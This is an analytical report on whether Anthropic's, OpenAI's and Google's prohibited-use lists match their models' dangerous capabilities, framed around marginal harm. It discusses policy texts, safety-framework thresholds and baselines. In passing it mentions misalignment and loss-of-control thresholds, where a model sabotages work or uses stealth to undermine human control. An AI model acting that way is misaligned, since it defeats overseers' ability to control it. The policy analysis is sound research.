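# Do AI developers' lists of prohibited uses match their models' most dangerous capabilities?

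## Prohibited uses, dangerous capabilities and marginal harm

Companies that develop general-purpose AI models publish two kinds of document about the harm those models could do. A usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, lists what customers may not do with a model. A safety framework lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the protections it will add if a model has them.

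OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property". This rule concerns purpose, since the same technical work is acceptable on one's own computer and forbidden on a stranger's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's account of its safety tests on one model, instead describes an ability, which does not depend on who the user is or what they want. It reports that, given suitable tools and access, GPT-6 Astra can discover previously unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing the individual steps.

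Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has the same split in its documents. Its *Usage Policy* bars users from discovering or exploiting vulnerabilities (flaws that an intruder could use) without the system owner's authorization. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview could, when directed by a user, find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (those still unknown to the software's maker) in every major operating system and web browser.

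### What the two documents are for

Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers and found that they make their prohibitions legally binding by writing them into terms of service or model licences. These policies list forbidden content and activities and allow the developer to punish violations, for example by limiting a user's queries or closing the account. They apply to users, while a separate model behaviour policy covers what the model itself may do. The two can differ; for example, many developers train their models to be polite, but none of them bans users for writing something rude. In a shorter version of the study, Klyman noted that a clear policy can dissuade people even where nobody enforces it, since most users are not bad actors. The effect is presumably weakest on the few who intend serious harm.

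Safety frameworks have a narrower scope. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, says they typically cover a small set of severe and irreversible risks, with thresholds at which a company may pause deployment or further development until it has sufficient protections. These thresholds are based on what a model can do. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives two alternative conditions for the company's Critical level in cybersecurity. One, which mentions no user, motive or victim, is that a model can plan and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from start to finish, given only a general goal.

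Neither document measures harm, because the list of prohibited uses omits how much a model helps with each use, and the list of dangerous capabilities omits how often people will misuse them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) criticize safety frameworks for the second omission in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They argue that capability is only a source of risk, and that analyses built on it often miss who would attack, whom they would target and how the harm would occur. Comparing the two lists requires a quantity that both could track.

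### Marginal harm

That quantity is marginal harm: the expected harm that occurs because a model is available, beyond what would have happened without it. Over a fixed period such as a year,

> marginal harm = the sum, over all threats, of attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance of success without it) × harm per success

A threat here means one type of attacker pursuing one type of harm by one route. Murray and colleagues model risk using how often someone starts an attack, how likely the whole sequence of steps is to succeed, and how much damage follows. They first estimate the risk without AI, then how much AI changes it.

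The figures in the following example are invented.

| | Scams | Weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100,000 | 5 |
| Chance of success without the model | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Chance of success with the model | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Loss per success | $2,000 | $10 billion |
| Expected loss without the model | $2.0 million | $50 million |
| Expected loss with the model | $2.4 million | $150 million |
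| Marginal harm | $400,000 | $100 million |

The model adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success in both columns, but the marginal harm differs by a factor of 250. The model causes 200 additional successful scams every year and, on average, one additional weapon attack per century, so in nearly every year the records would show scams and no weapon attacks.

The inputs to this ranking vary widely in quality. Scams are common enough to count, but the count depends on whether an attempt means one message or one cultivated victim. If there were 25 million attempts instead of 100,000, the scams would rank equal to the weapon. The ranking is also sensitive to how much the model raises the weapon builder's chance of success. If the increase were 0.0008 percentage points instead of 0.2, the two threats would again be equal. No experiment could measure a difference that small. Even to distinguish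 a 0.1% chance of success from a 0.3% chance reliably, a trial would need close to 8,000 participants in each group, all attempting to build a weapon.

Estimates for real threats have the same weakness. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk that a lone attacker or very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti assumed AI systems that enable an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza, and that help plan the attack. Without further safeguards, Righetti estimated, these systems would raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. The 90% interval for expected deaths with the AI systems runs from 1,200 to 305,000. The top of that range is about 250 times the bottom, which is as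 large as the gap between the invented scams and the invented weapon.

Other forecasters have reached similar central figures. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed Righetti's model, and their median estimate of the chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained several specified capabilities. The estimated increases therefore range from five to seven times. But these are judgments and should be treated with caution, because the median respondent in the forecasting study expected models to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, and a follow-up test found that they had already done so.

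The formula also doesn't account for changes in how attackers and defenders behave. It holds the number of attempts fixed, but a model that makes an attack easier or cheaper may attract more attackers. If the model caused the invented scams to double to 200,000 attempts, total losses would rise from $2.0 million to $4.8 million, and the marginal harm would be $2.8 million instead of $400,000. Righetti allows for this by assuming that more people would try. In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a LessWrong post, a reader raised the same point about cyberattacks and added that defenders who lose enough money will improve their defences, which would reduce the harm. The author accepted both points.

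The sum also needs a full list of threats, because a threat that nobody has thought of counts as zero. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed current practice in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* and concluded that most organizations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI developed its threat models after deciding which categories of risk to track, although the threat models should have guided that choice.

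### Capability, uplift and total harm

Discussions of AI risk often confuse marginal harm with capability, uplift or total harm. A capability is something a model can do, such as write a convincing scam message, and a developer can test for it without involving a scammer. Uplift is how much better a person does a task with the model than with the best other tools. In both columns of the example, it is 0.2 percentage points. Total harm is all the harm attackers do, with or without the model's help. In the scam column, it is $2.4 million, of which $2.0 million would have been lost anyway.

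A model's striking capability may give no uplift if people could already get the same help elsewhere, and even large uplift can cause little marginal harm if few people attempt the misuse or if it does little damage when they succeed. Counts of incidents in which criminals used AI are closer to a measure of total harm than of marginal harm. If all 1,200 successful scammers in the example had used the model, all 1,200 scams would be counted as AI-related, although 1,000 of them would have succeeded without it.

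### The choice of baseline

Every term in the formula that describes the world "without the model" depends on what one assumes would replace the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) brought this question into the debate about AI misuse as "marginal risk" in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Some researchers had argued that these models were dangerous because they could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics. Kapoor and colleagues answered that this information was already on the public internet, so showing that the models could provide it did not establish how much risk they added.

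They proposed that any analysis of misuse should identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, give evidence of marginal risk, consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and state its uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They then judged the marginal risk of open models in two cases. They considered it low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers and defenders had long used other tools for this. They considered it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models made these much easier for non-experts to produce. The judgment about software flaws dates from February 2024, and the abilities that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 have made the evidence behind it out of date, but the method does not depend on that judgment.

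The invented weapon shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose a plotter with a search engine has the 0.1% chance of success. The model's marginal harm is then $100 million. If the plotter could instead recruit an expert who would raise the chance to 0.25%, the model's marginal harm is only $25 million. If a rival company's open-weight model would already give the plotter a 0.3% chance, the first model's marginal harm is zero.

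In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk of their models relative to competitors' models. Some of these frameworks allowed the company to relax its own safeguards if a competitor released a similarly capable model with weaker ones, on the reasoning that the dangerous help would be available anyway. Williams and colleagues argue that, for misuse, this reasoning holds only if attackers know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both models together, and they doubt all three conditions.

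A deeper problem with counting rival models as part of the baseline is that each new model can look safe while the risks add up. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as 2023 technology, from one that includes the most dangerous models already on the market. Five successive releases might each raise the weapon plotter's chance of success by 0.04 percentage points. With the later baseline, each developer would report a marginal harm of $20 million, although together the releases would have added $100 million in harm.

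The LessWrong post *Marginal Risk is BS* is harsher, arguing that the concept of marginal risk has become an institution that justifies unacceptable risks. Measuring only marginal risk can indeed understate the danger each developer poses. If three developers each had an independent 80% chance of causing the same catastrophe, the total chance would be 99.2%, and removing any one of them would lower it only to 96%. Each could truthfully say that it added only about three percentage points.

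The objection counts against using a low estimate of marginal harm as an excuse, but the comparison is still necessary because without it we cannot tell whether a prohibition prevents anything. The right baseline depends on the question. For one developer's rule, it is whatever a would-be attacker would use if that developer refused, which may be a rival model, a search engine or nothing. For the industry's rules taken together, it is a world without such models. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models.

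### Three forms of mismatch

A list of prohibited uses can fail to match marginal harm by omitting a dangerous capability, forbidding a use to which the model adds little harm, or misplacing the line between allowed and prohibited uses.

Usage policies most clearly omit dangers that do not come from the user. OpenAI strengthened its protections for GPT-6 Astra against harmful cyber actions arising from misuse or from misalignment, in which the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. A usage policy binds customers, so it cannot address misalignment. Policies also omit some kinds of ordinary misuse. In April 2024, Klyman found that only 7 of the 30 policies explicitly prohibited weapons, although most policies contain general bans on illegal use that would cover many of the same uses.

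Some prohibitions, at the other extreme, cover activities that hardly need a model. OpenAI forbids using its services for real money gambling, which ran on ordinary software long before language models existed. A model may add little even to a serious crime if existing defences work equally well against people and machines. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of email filters, which catch phishing messages (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) whether a person or a model wrote them. Preventing marginal harm is a weak reason for such rules, though a developer may have good legal or moral reasons for them.

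The hardest cases are those in which harmful and legitimate users need the same help. A security team looking for flaws in its employer's software asks a model for much the same thing as an intruder does. As Kapoor and colleagues observed, finding vulnerabilities is not necessarily misuse, and a developer that monitors its model has to tell legitimate requests from harmful ones. Anthropic's policy draws the line at authorization, as the law and professional custom would. But the conversation alone can't establish whether a user is authorized, because an intruder can claim to be. If the developer instead refuses all such requests, defenders can't use the model to find and repair flaws.

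In these mismatches, the wording of the policy differs from what the threats would call for. A mismatch in enforcement arises when the safeguards behind the wording are too weak or too strong for the harm at stake. Enforcement can be stricter or looser than the policy's wording. Anthropic states that triggering one of its automatic blocks does not by itself indicate a violation, and it runs verification programmes through which security and life science users can apply for adjusted safeguards, so its filters stop some work that its policy permits. Open-weight models have the opposite problem. The licence may forbid exactly the right uses, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that users can run a downloaded model on their own hardware, where the developer by default cannot see what they do with it.

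## What the lists of prohibited uses contain

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google differ widely in how much detail their lists of prohibited uses give. Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November 2026. It lists 88 prohibitions that apply to every user, in fifteen sections, and sets conditions for uses such as medical advice and credit decisions. OpenAI's policy took effect on 20 November 2026 and consists largely of entries a few words long, under headings such as "Protect people" and "Respect privacy". Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has twenty items under four headings. Google last modified it on 17 December 2024 and had not replaced it by August 2026.

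All three texts also ban illegal or illicit activity in general. That ban gives users and the staff who review their accounts little guidance when the same work can be lawful or criminal depending on who does it and why.

### Cyber operations, biology and persuasion

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Eight items, from finding vulnerabilities to managing botnets, plus a section on critical infrastructure | One line on damaging or breaching another's system or property | Phishing, malware, and disruption of infrastructure or services |
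| Biology | Biological weapons and their precursors; changing an agent's transmissibility, virulence or resistance to countermeasures | One line for all weapons, with biological weapons inside an abbreviation | No mention of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons |
| Persuasion | Fifteen items in three sections, mostly on deception and election interference | Manipulation, deceit and impersonation; also political campaigning and lobbying | Five items, all on deception |

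Anthropic's section on cyber operations describes techniques that a security specialist would recognize, such as bypassing authentication or hiding remote access tools in a device's firmware (its built-in software). Six of the eight items apply only to unauthorized work. The other two, on malicious code and on denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic, have no such condition, but the section exempts lawful security research on one's own systems, with the owner's permission, or within an authorized programme for reporting flaws.

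OpenAI's single line covers most of the same conduct because it concerns systems that belong to someone else. Google's list doesn't mention searching for vulnerabilities. Only a broader rule, such as the one against facilitating harm to others' infrastructure, could cover a person who used Google's model to find an unknown flaw in a hospital's software and then sold the flaw. Google wrote its list more than a year before Anthropic and OpenAI reported, in 2026, that their strongest models could find unknown flaws.

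The texts differ more on biology. OpenAI forbids "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE", an abbreviation for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. This rule covers a terrorist who asks for help with a pathogen, but it is less clear whether it covers a researcher who wants to know which mutations would help a virus spread between mammals and has no intention of making a weapon.

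Anthropic's policy is more explicit about this case. Besides biological weapons, it forbids modifying, designing or testing biological or chemical agents to "adjust or optimize" their lethality, transmissibility, virulence, persistence in the environment, or resistance to detection or medical countermeasures. The item describes laboratory work and mentions no motive. Read literally, it covers making a virus less virulent, which is how researchers produce some vaccines. The section's heading is about weapons, so a narrower reading is possible, but unlike the cybersecurity section, it has no exemption for legitimate research. Anthropic instead refers life scientists to its verification programme.

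This difference between Anthropic's rules on cyber and biology makes some sense in terms of marginal harm. Because one successful biological attack could start an epidemic, a developer has reason to forbid the hazardous step itself, whatever the user intends, even though the ban also hinders legitimate researchers. A similar ban on finding software flaws would hinder far more legitimate work, because defenders look for flaws constantly.

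Google's list covers biological weapons only indirectly, through bans on facilitating terrorism, violence and illegal activity. Its example of illegal activity is giving instructions for making or obtaining illegal or regulated substances. Plotting to release a pathogen clearly breaks these rules, but working on a pathogen that no law restricts may not if the user mentions no plot.

On persuasion, all three companies mostly prohibit deception about who is speaking or what is true. Four of Google's five items end with "in order to deceive", and the fifth concerns fraud, scams and other deceptive actions. Anthropic forbids fake personas, concealed sponsorship, false claims about voting and networks of websites that pose as independent. Even its rule on mass automated calls to voters applies only if the calls conceal their artificial origin, so reaching many people does not by itself break the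 rule.

The policies hardly address persuasive power, meaning how far a message changes what people believe or do. Anthropic's nearest rule bars products that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques" to impair people's decision-making. OpenAI forbids using its services to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. Neither policy defines manipulation, and an accurate argument from an openly identified source would probably not count, however persuasive a model made it. The rules therefore fit the danger if models add harm mainly by making lies easier to produce and spread, but largely fail to cover it if the harm comes from models being unusually convincing while telling the truth.

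### Licences for open-weight models

The rules for open-weight models vary even more, because some developers attach a list of prohibited uses to the licence and others attach none. Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama 3.1 models (2024) forbids military uses, espionage, weapon development, malware, disinformation and fake reviews. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT License, a standard software licence that allows people to use, change and sell the software for any purpose as long as they keep the copyright notice. Using R1 to attack a hospital would still be a crime, but it would not breach the licence.

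DeepSeek has terms for its hosted service, so the same developer can restrict what people do through its website while leaving those who download a model free to do the same things. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek's terms with those of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025, and found substantial variation in how strict and specific the restrictions were. It also identified particular complications for researchers in security and computational social science.

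### Grave and minor prohibitions side by side

Each list mixes the most serious prohibitions with much less serious ones. OpenAI bans real money gambling in the same list as weapons development, and academic dishonesty in the same list as election interference. One item on Google's list is "Spam, phishing, or malware". Anthropic's universal prohibitions include spam, erotic chat, and submitting AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution. In November 2026, Anthropic added "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models" to the section that covers promoting suicide and making intimate images of people without their consent.

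The companies disagree about several of these smaller prohibitions. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) forbade gambling and betting on sports, but its current policy does not mention either. Anthropic and Google forbid sexually explicit content in general. OpenAI forbids sexual violence, non-consensual content and anything that sexualizes or exposes minors, but has no general rule against erotica for adults. The models' capabilities do not easily explain these differences, since all three companies' models can write erotica and discuss betting odds.

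The order and length of a list are not a ranking of risk. Anthropic's list has four items on sexually explicit content and only two that name biological agents or weapons. Child safety was the first section in the June 2024 version and is now the seventh, but nothing suggests that Anthropic considers it less important. Drafters need more words when a rule is hard to define, and they may split one prohibition into several items so that users can find their own case.

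The wording does treat some harms differently. Anthropic and OpenAI both commit to reporting child sexual abuse material to outside authorities, but neither makes such a commitment in its rules on weapons. OpenAI writes that users may "never" use its services for the practices in its privacy list, such as compiling facial recognition databases without consent, but uses its usual "cannot" in its weapons rule. The difference probably reflects drafting habits more than a judgement that facial recognition is worse than a nerve agent.

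None of the three texts presents its rule on weapons as a red line, a prohibition without exceptions. Google may make exceptions to any of its rules for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. OpenAI may grant specific partners exceptions to certain restrictions, and Anthropic may tailor its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers. The companies are very unlikely to use these powers to approve a biological weapon, but readers have to infer this because the policies do not limit the exceptions to the milder rules.

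Earlier studies of such policies counted and classified their rules, and their results have the same limits. In the 2024 study of 30 developers, Klyman grouped the policies' restrictions into 127 types. The number and type of restrictions varied so much between developers that Klyman warned of fragmentation in the AI supply chain, where one company often builds its product on another's model. Klyman also found that developers used the policies to keep competitors or particular industries from using their models, which has little to do with severe harm.

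Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded*, added governments to the comparison. They extracted risks from 16 company policies and eight government policies in the European Union, the United States and China, and arranged them in a four-level taxonomy called AIR 2024. The top level divides risks into system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights risks, and the lowest has 314 categories. The taxonomy shows where company and government rules overlap and which topics only one side mentions. But it counts each category once, however severe the harm. Both studies also predate the current policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

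### AI research and the training of rival models

None of the three lists forbids using a model to automate AI research, although some safety frameworks treat this ability as a source of severe risk. Anthropic and OpenAI do restrict a related activity, using their models to train other models. Anthropic forbids training an AI model on Claude's outputs without prior authorization. OpenAI's rule applies only to models intended as alternatives to its own, but it covers more of the development work. Customers may not use OpenAI's models to prepare training data for such a model, create the simulated tasks on which it would practise, or score its answers.

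OpenAI gives a safety reason for this rule: training on its outputs can transfer capabilities to a new model without the safeguards. The rule's scope fits a commercial reason better, because it covers any model that competes with OpenAI's, even a harmless one, and leaves out dangerous models that don't compete. A rule designed around the stated danger would depend on the new model's capabilities and safeguards.

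OpenAI expressly permits research, software development and the evaluation of models within these limits. A laboratory could therefore use an OpenAI model to propose experiments, write the code to run them and analyse the results. This would be allowed even if the work rapidly made AI systems more capable, as long as the model did not help supply training material for a substitute.

A usage policy would offer only weak protection against the danger of automated AI research. The leading developers are best placed to automate this research because they have unreleased models and large amounts of computing power. A ban on customers doing so might restrain outside laboratories, but it would not affect the developer's internal research.

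### Clauses that follow the law

Many of the privacy rules closely resemble Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which lists practices the EU prohibits. The resemblance is clearest in OpenAI's privacy list, whose six specific entries are compared below with Article 5 as adopted in 2024.

| OpenAI's privacy list | Counterpart in Article 5 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition databases without consent | Building such databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV | OpenAI's rule covers images from any source |
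| Real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces | The same practice when used for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions | OpenAI's rule covers every purpose and lists no exceptions |
| A person's likeness, without consent, in ways that could confuse authenticity | None | |
| Classifying people by social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data | Social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated ill-treatment; inferring traits such as race or religion from biometric data | OpenAI's rule requires no ill-treatment |
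| Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | The same practice, with the same exception | Almost none |
| Predicting crime solely from personal traits or profiling | The same practice | The Act exempts tools that support a human assessment based on facts |

Five of the six entries have a counterpart in Article 5. The two remaining practices in Article 5, harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, appear in shorter form under another of OpenAI's headings. Several of OpenAI's rules cover the same subject as the Act but omit its qualifications, which makes them simpler and much broader. Read literally, OpenAI's ban on evaluating people by their social behaviour or personal traits would cover a manager who asked for help describing how well an employee works with others.

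The timing also points to the Act. OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act* said that the bans would take effect in February 2025, and on 29 January 2025 OpenAI recorded a change to "clarify prohibitions under applicable laws". OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* describes the practices the Act forbids and refers customers to the Usage Policies for further explanation. The changelog does not give the date each prohibition was added, so some may be older.

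The wording of Anthropic's policy shows its borrowing from the EU AI Act. The June 2024 version forbade sorting people by biometric data to infer traits ranging from race and political opinions to sex life and sexual orientation, and Article 5 of the Act lists the same traits in the same order. Anthropic's rule on subliminal and manipulative techniques is also close to the Act's. The 2024 policy banned, without exception, systems that infer people's emotions, and the current one adds the Act's exception for medical or safety reasons. *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) lists "an evolving landscape of laws and regulations" among the factors behind Anthropic's changes.

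Some rules that match the EU AI Act did not come from it. Anthropic prohibited social scoring, predictive policing and facial recognition in September 2023, before the EU had agreed on a final text. The European Commission had proposed a ban on social scoring in 2021, so Anthropic may have followed the proposal, or Anthropic and the Commission may both have responded to the same public debate.

A developer has good reason to keep a rule that comes from the law, since it and its customers could otherwise face penalties. But the rule's legal origin is weak evidence that a general-purpose model adds much harm in that area. Article 5 applies to all kinds of AI systems, including specialized software that matches faces in camera footage, a task to which a chatbot contributes little. Article 5 also does not specifically address cyberattacks or biological weapons, so drafters could not copy wording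 from it on those subjects.

A usage policy can also resemble a law without having been influenced by it. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Donelson, notes that OpenAI's 2025 rule on professional advice aligns with state laws, including California's rules on AI-generated messages to patients. It doesn't establish that those laws prompted OpenAI to change its policy.

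### What prompted other changes

The companies' announcements and changelogs give several other reasons for changes, but they may leave out legal or commercial motives.

| In force from | Change | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI adds separate rules for different services | Clearer and more service-specific guidance |
| September 2025 | Anthropic adds a section on computer and network attacks | More capable agents, and misuse it had detected |
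| September 2025 | Anthropic narrows its ban on political content | Users' complaints about blocked legitimate work |
| November 2026 | Anthropic gathers its rules on fake accounts and websites into one section | Observed influence operations |
| November 2026 | Anthropic adds controls for autonomous physical actions | Use of Claude to take such actions |

The clearest link between the prohibitions and new capabilities is in cybersecurity. In 2023, Anthropic's policy covered hacking in two broad items, in a list that began with spam. The 2024 version moved them, almost unchanged, to a section on privacy and identity. In 2025, Anthropic added a separate section on cybersecurity. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) tied this section to rapid advances in agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, and to misuse described in an earlier threat report. Hacking was already prohibited,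 but the new section describes what it looks like when a model can do much of the work.

The history of the biology rule is less well documented. Anthropic's 2023 and 2024 texts referred to weapons, explosives and "dangerous materials" without naming biological weapons. The September 2025 version named them, in a clause recorded by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic's announcement of that version explained the new cyber section but did not mention weapons, although naming biological weapons was one of the changes most relevant to severe harm.

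Observed misuse informed Anthropic's policy more explicitly in 2026. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) cites new patterns of misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance, drawn from its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also states that the company regularly updates the policy according to how people use its models. This approach prioritises harms that a developer can observe over rare attacks that nobody has yet attempted.

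Much of the new text in 2026 restated existing rules, so a longer policy can forbid much the same conduct as the shorter one it replaced. Anthropic described most of its changes as clarifications and noted that rules spread across four sections had already prohibited networks of fake accounts. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) consists mainly of clarified restrictions and principles that the company had published before, though it also lists an approval requirement for intermediaries that give others access to its models.

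Other changes followed new products or a broader customer base. OpenAI reorganized its rules in January 2024, when users could build their own versions of ChatGPT, known as GPTs (Bai, 2024, *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*). The new rules prohibited GPTs aimed at children under 13, for example. In the same revision, OpenAI also removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses. According to EEDesignIt's *OpenAI Changes ‘Military and Warfare’ Usage Ban Wording*, a spokesperson said OpenAI wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, now that ordinary users could build GPTs. The ban on developing or using weapons remained. The current policy allows national security and intelligence uses if OpenAI reviews and approves them.

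Developers also remove rules as a technology becomes ordinary. In February 2021, OpenAI clarified that customers could not build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts. Its current list does not contain this restriction. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, notes that Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer treats automatically published media content as a high-risk use requiring human review and disclosure.

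Anthropic has loosened its rules on political content more than any others. In 2023, it prohibited businesses from using its models for political advocacy, lobbying and targeted election campaigns. In 2024, it extended the prohibition to all users and explicitly barred them from promoting a candidate, party, issue or position, which, read literally, covered an ordinary letter to a newspaper. By 2025, Anthropic had concluded that this was too broad. It said that the original ban had been appropriate given the unknown risks of AI-generated political content, but that users had found that it hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. The revised rules prohibited deception, disruption of democratic processes, and the targeting of voters.

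Until November 2026, Anthropic barred "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Rijo reports that the new policy omits this rule. It was the only political rule that addressed a possible source of persuasive power, since it applied to tailored messages even when they were true. OpenAI still forbids political campaigning and lobbying outright. A campaign that openly uses a model to write accurate appeals, each adapted to one voter from data it lawfully holds, breaks OpenAI's rules but apparently none of Anthropic's.

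## What safety frameworks and capability tests single out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind forbid many uses of their models, but their safety frameworks set capability thresholds for only a few dangers. All three have thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for automating AI research. They differ on whether to set thresholds for cyber operations and manipulation.

Most prohibited uses have no threshold because the frameworks cover only extreme harm. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns catastrophic risks such as "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Child sexual abuse material and most fraud fall outside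 both definitions, so their absence from the frameworks doesn't mean the companies consider them minor.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm, a way to measure abilities that correspond closely to it, and a threat model in which the harm is severe. The outcome must also be "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not cause it at the same scale and cost with older tools, such as those of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or have no feasible remedy.

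The "net new" criterion is close to a test for marginal harm, but the measurability and immediacy criteria favour sudden, testable dangers over slow, diffuse ones. A harm can be very large even if nobody knows how to test for the relevant ability, or if the damage builds up over a decade.

### The current thresholds

The table summarizes OpenAI's April 2025 framework, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (effective 8 July 2026), and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

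| Domain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use such weapons; or replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale"; a lower level covers significant harm. Nuclear and radiological threats are included |
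| Cyber operations | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: develops working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or plans and executes novel attacks from a general goal | None | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Manipulation | None since April 2025 | None | Exploratory: changes beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes contexts, adding expected harm at severe scale |
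| Automated AI research | High: equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineering assistant. Critical: fully automates AI research | Can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Has substantially accelerated AI progress; or can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at comparable cost |
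| Loss of control | No threshold, but several related abilities under study | Could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that it might significantly undermine human control |

Crossing a threshold has different consequences at each company. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and requires them during development as well for a model at the Critical level. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached one of its critical levels.

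Anthropic used to imply that it would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organization GovAI, that the February 2026 rewrite dropped this commitment and turned the most demanding protections into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still commits to maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its competitors do.

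The companies also use different baselines to measure how much a model would help someone cause harm. OpenAI compares a would-be weapon maker who has the model with someone who has the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, while Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. These baselines are fixed, so a new model can't look safe merely because its predecessor was nearly as dangerous. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold has no baseline, so a model could meet it even if attackers already had the same ability by other means.

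Google DeepMind comes closest to describing marginal harm, since its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation all refer to additional expected harm. But no test measures expected harm directly, so the company must translate each threshold into scenarios and judge from a model's performance in them how it would affect the world. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, describes the latest version as an improvement that still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. OpenAI's thresholds are more concrete and easier to check, but meeting one is weaker evidence of how much harm will follow.

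### How the thresholds have moved

Developers write their own thresholds and can revise them as models get close. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic's new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a more demanding one about the overall pace of AI progress.

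Anthropic has since revised the remaining threshold twice. Under the July version, a model can cross it only if AI progress speeds up. If AI did much of the research but other sources of progress slowed, so that the overall pace held steady, the model would not cross it. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

This sequence doesn't establish that Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid crossing it. The company published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 even though it had judged that the model did not require one. But Williams and Freund describe an incentive problem in the old policy. Crossing a threshold would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed it. Weaker consequences reduce that incentive, but they also make the declaration less important.

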